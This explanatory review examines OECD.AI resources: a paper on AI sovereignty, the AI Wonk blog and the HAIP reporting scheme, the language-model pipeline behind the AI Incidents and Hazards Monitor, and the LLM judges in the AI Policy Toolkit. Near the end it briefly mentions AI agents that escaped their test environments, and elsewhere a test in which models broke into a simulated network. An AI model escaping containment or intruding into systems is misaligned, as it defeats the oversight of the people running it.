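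Kim Phuc Tran, a researcher at the University of Lille, released *Who Can Change Course?* in June 2026 and revised it in October. The paper is about "AI sovereignty", a loose term for a country's control over the AI it depends on. Tran argues that the domestic models and data centres governments often cite as proof of this control aren't enough. Institutions must also be able to learn from experience with an AI system, correct it, replace it if necessary, and let people challenge it.

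Most of the paper is a review of 72 sources, with the United States, China and France as cases. Tran also uses the OECD's component scores to describe each country's resources, comparing each score with the median for that component. Because the OECD has no scores for China, Tran uses an International Monetary Fund index of how prepared countries are to adopt AI. Its 2023 scores are 0.771 for the United States, 0.698 for France and 0.635 for China. Tran keeps the two indexes separate, which seems right because they measure different things and refer to different years.

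France scores well above the median for policy and infrastructure but only at the median for jobs and skills, and its national audit office has found that AI is spreading unevenly. Perhaps the country lacks people with the practical skills to use what it has built. Tran suggests looking into this but warns that the scores don't prove it, because the components measure different things and the gap between their scores has no clear meaning. Similarly, a high American research score doesn't show that a public agency could assess an AI system without the supplier's help.

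Tran uses two imaginary hospitals to explain what the scores leave out. In the first, a committee can suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to work without it. In the second, switching to another system would be easy, but nobody has a duty to consider a well-founded complaint. The hospitals need different remedies, but researchers could not distinguish them using any national score for policy or infrastructure. They would need records of particular decisions, including who raised a problem, who had to respond and whether anything changed.

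Tran also objects to combining everything into one number, because an index that lets technical capability make up for weak public accountability would hide the difference between them. This is a good reason to use the component scores and ignore any overall total. The objection also applies within each of the five components, which already combine several indicators, so a country can reach the same policy score in more than one way.

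## The blog, the incident monitor, the policy toolkit and their users

Readers who want particular cases instead of country scores can turn to the blog, AIM and the policy toolkit.

### The AI Wonk blog

OECD staff, government officials, companies, civil society groups and independent experts write for the blog, the AI Wonk. Posts have a label for the author's sector, such as "Government" or "Business". In October 2026 the OECD used the blog's front page, *The AI Wonk*, to describe it as a space for the OECD's expert network and guests. By late November the OECD had renamed the page *The AI Wonk Blog*, put "OECD experts" first and promised "evidence-based insights". Both versions have the same disclaimer that opinions are the authors' own and don't necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD, GPAI or their member countries. The disclaimer also appears on posts by OECD staff.

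The front page lists no rules for choosing posts, so a reader can't tell from it whether the OECD invited a company to write or the company offered. Another OECD site, the Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI), publishes its rules in *Contributing a Guest Blog*, which requires each guest post to serve at least one of a list of objectives.

An author's interest matters most when they write about a scheme they take part in. At the G7's request, the OECD runs the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Reporting Framework, through which companies publish reports on how they manage AI risks. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the Secretariat checks that each report is complete and comes from an eligible country, but does not verify its substance.

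In July 2026 Paula Goldman, chief ethical and humane use officer of the software company Salesforce, wrote *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* for the blog. She argued that differing national rules are a main obstacle to responsible use of AI and that companies need a common framework. She disclosed that Salesforce was one of the first companies to submit a report and had contributed to the second version of the framework. Her argument may well be right, since a firm operating in many countries saves work by answering one set of questions. But such a firm also gains from a voluntary scheme that gives it public recognition without checking its answers. Her post is therefore good evidence of why a company joins, but weak evidence that the scheme makes AI safer.

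Staff posts on the same scheme contain more checkable detail. In *Inside AI risk management*, Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026) counted 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026, compared with 25 published in 2025. A week later, in *Governing agentic AI*, Russo and Choi (2026) looked at the 26 organisations that build or use AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with some independence. Twenty reported specific practices for identifying agents' risks, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach.

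Staff have an interest too, because the OECD wants more organisations to join. More than 50 had pledged to report when the new version launched in May, according to the OECD (2026). By September there were 31 reports, which was a slow start, although organisations can still submit. The figures also describe what companies say they do. The new version links to the site's catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, so that organisations can cite tools they use and add new ones.

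### How a news story becomes an incident

The OECD introduced AIM in November 2023. An expert group on AI incidents started it, with support from the McGovern foundation. The definitions are in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*:

- An **AI incident** is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights or other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment.
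- An **AI hazard** is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

It is an incident if a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, and a hazard if the maker recalls the car because a fault could cause a crash.

Since November 2024 the process has had five steps:

1. Event Registry, a company that monitors the news, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". It gives AIM the events tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
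2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and removes those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. If an "incident" has three articles and the models classify two of them as hazards, it becomes a hazard. If none of the articles qualifies, the event is out.
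4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and the people affected. It works from three articles in different outlets, chosen by the outlets' ranking in their own countries.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD does not describe any human review of entries in the incident monitor, and it says it does not verify the information in the articles. The monitor collects articles for four days after an event. It is likely to list later articles as a separate event, so a long court case could appear several times.

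### What the counts measure

The OECD showed about 19,533 incidents and hazards on 1 December 2026, and its *AIM* page showed about 19,660 on 5 December, an increase of about 32 a day. The OECD's methodology gives two daily averages, 10 and 30, and the increase is much closer to 30.

The total includes hazards, so it does not measure the number of harms. On 5 December, 11 of the 17 entries at the top of the list were hazards. Three of these were warnings about AI from Bill Gates, Jaan Tallinn (an investor in Anthropic) and the head of the British intelligence service MI6. Another was Tesla's plan to offer self-driving worldwide by 2027. A few days earlier, the monitor classed as a hazard a rumour that an AI lab had broken a common form of encryption, although experts had found no evidence of a breach.

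Some entries are harder to defend even under the OECD's broad definitions. The same fall in the price of Bitcoin appears as two hazards. A cyberattack on Canadian government networks appears as two incidents, one of which also includes a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. The AI-written explanation for that entry classifies the test as actual harm. In Taiwan, bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a scammer who had used AI-generated photos. The explanation describes the harm as "narrowly averted" but classifies the case as an incident, though it looks like a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

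These few recent entries are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate AIM's error rate. Such mistakes are fairly easy to find in AIM because every entry has a written reason for its label.

Even if its labels were perfect, AIM could only find what the press reports. If AI caused the same number of injuries in two years, but newspapers covered 10% of them in the first year and 20% in the second, AIM's count would double. The OECD partly corrects for this by also showing incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI events in the news, and says this share has gone down. But the share also depends on how much else journalists write about AI. If AI events rose from 1,000 to 2,000 a day and incidents from 10 to 15, the share would fall from 1% to 0.75%, even though reported incidents rose by half.

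Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage of AI risks in six countries. Social, economic and environmental risks made up a much smaller share of coverage in Israeli and Indian outlets than in American, British, South African and Australian ones. Within the United States, right-leaning outlets gave most attention to malicious use of AI and left-leaning ones to social, economic and environmental risks. The study looked at news coverage in general, but AIM depends on that coverage, so differences between countries in AIM may partly reflect what their news outlets choose to report.

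The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted AIM's reports into 14 themes and found that some were taking up a growing share of coverage, some came and went, and others were declining. A theme can decline because the harm has become rarer or because editors have lost interest. A change of method in November 2024 also complicates comparisons over time. The OECD used older machine-learning techniques before then, and it is still reclassifying the earlier entries.

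The OECD plans to add an open submission process, court rulings and regulators' decisions to AIM, which would help it cover harms that never reach the news. For now, AIM is probably most useful for finding cases. In a post the OECD published on 4 December 2026, for example, three outside experts linked to an AIM entry about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. Their argument relied on a record of that event and didn't depend on the total number of events.

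### The AI Policy Toolkit

The OECD released the first version of the AI Policy Toolkit in 2026, under the GPAI name, to help governments turn principles into policy, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*. The toolkit has two parts, a questionnaire and a search tool. Governments with clear priorities can go straight to the search tool.

The questionnaire covers six areas:

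- governance and institutions
- research, investment and commercialisation
- energy, connectivity and computing power
- data governance
- adoption and use
- human capital and education

Different ministries can fill in different areas. For each policy, such as an AI skills programme for public sector workers, the official chooses "No/Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" or "Yes/Implemented". The toolkit then lists what is in place and what is missing. Because "no" and "don't know" are a single option, a policy listed as missing may only be another ministry's programme that the official hadn't heard of.

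In its documentation, the OECD says the first version of the toolkit leaves out any policy for which it has no relevant examples. This avoids sending officials to an empty page, but it also means a government can't use the questionnaire to discover needs that nobody in the OECD's collection has addressed, which may be the ones where it most wants help.

The search covers the Policy Navigator, 1,808 OECD publications and 58 posts from the AI Wonk. The software splits each document into passages and represents the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers. It then finds passages close in meaning to the OECD's description of the policy. Three language models then evaluate up to 50 documents per policy and region.

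Suppose the policy is the skills programme and the search finds a national strategy with two paragraphs on training civil servants. Each judge receives the description of the policy, the best-matching passages and details such as the country. It answers yes only if the document deals with the policy in substance. The result depends on the votes and on a confidence figure between 0 and 1:

| Votes for the document | Confidence | What happens |
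|---|---|---|
| None | below 0.30 | The toolkit excludes it |
| One | 0.30–0.70 | An OECD analyst reviews it |
| Two | 0.30–0.70 | An OECD analyst reviews it |
| Two or three | 0.70 or more | The toolkit can show it without review |

If two judges vote yes and one votes no, the strategy passes at a confidence of 0.75 but goes to an analyst at 0.60. The OECD doesn't explain how it calculates confidence. Confidence can't simply be the share of yes votes, because two out of three is 0.67, and then no document with two yes votes could pass automatically.

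The analyst can approve the strategy, remove it or replace it with a better document. Officials then see up to three examples from their own United Nations regional group, or up to ten from the whole world. The regional rule exists because interviewees wanted comparable examples, but it is rough. For example, Japan and Tuvalu are in the same group. Users can override the rule.

When an official opens a document, another model answers questions about it and shows the relevant pages alongside. The OECD limited each answer to one document because summaries of several can lose context and are harder to check. The limit seems sensible for officials who may have to defend a proposal in detail.

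The OECD acknowledges that it doesn't check whether the policies in the toolkit work, hasn't yet calibrated the judges against a fixed set of human decisions, and did no formal end-to-end beta test before release. It did show early versions to workshop participants and held 14 interviews or written exchanges. One of the workshops was for Africa, but none of the interviews or exchanges were with participants from that region.

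The planned calibration may not fix the judges' worst errors. The OECD intends to learn from cases in which analysts overrule the majority of the judges, but analysts review only flagged documents. If the judges confidently accept an irrelevant document or reject a good one, no analyst normally sees it. All three judges are also OpenAI models, so they may make the same mistakes, and their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears. Having people check a random sample of accepted and rejected documents would be a better test.

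The OECD's interviewees said the hardest part of AI policy was turning a strategy into action with limited staff and money. Officials can use the toolkit to find a document about another country's skills programme, but how much they learn about running one depends on what that government wrote down. The OECD plans to add factsheets on implementation as a third component.

### Who uses the site, and does it change policy?

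Researchers use OECD.AI as a source of data. Aaronson audited its policy database, and Tran used the index to compare countries' resources. According to the OECD, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also referred to OECD.AI in its preliminary report of 1 July 2026, along with the index, AIM and GPAI. These references don't show how much the panel relied on the site.

A citation also doesn't show that the site affected policy. For that, an official would have to find something there that led the government to do what it wouldn't otherwise have done. A convincing case might be a ministry that found a foreign rule through the Navigator, adapted it and said so. Visitor numbers could show how many people open the site, but not what they decide afterwards.

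The OECD claimed this kind of influence in a review of 2023, writing that OECD.AI had "helped members and other countries shape AI policy". That may be true, but it is the organisation's view of its own work. The wide use of the OECD's definition of an AI system is better evidence, but mainly of the Principles' influence.

So far there is evidence only of interest in the toolkit, which was released in 2026 and has had little time to affect a law or a budget. *From dialogue to delivery* (Russo, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in workshops in Bangkok saw value in it for making decisions and co-ordinating between ministries. The paper was written by people who work on the project, and the participants had helped to design the toolkit, so a favourable response is not surprising. The participants also asked how the toolkit could help them set priorities and how they could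 adapt it to their own countries, which suggests that they were still working out how to use it.

Some influence would be hard to trace in any case. The OECD encourages officials who find a useful example to contact the ministry responsible, and such conversations rarely leave a public record. Many of the people the OECD interviewed for the toolkit said they already used AI chatbots for early research. If a chatbot draws on an OECD page, an official may use the OECD's work without visiting the site.
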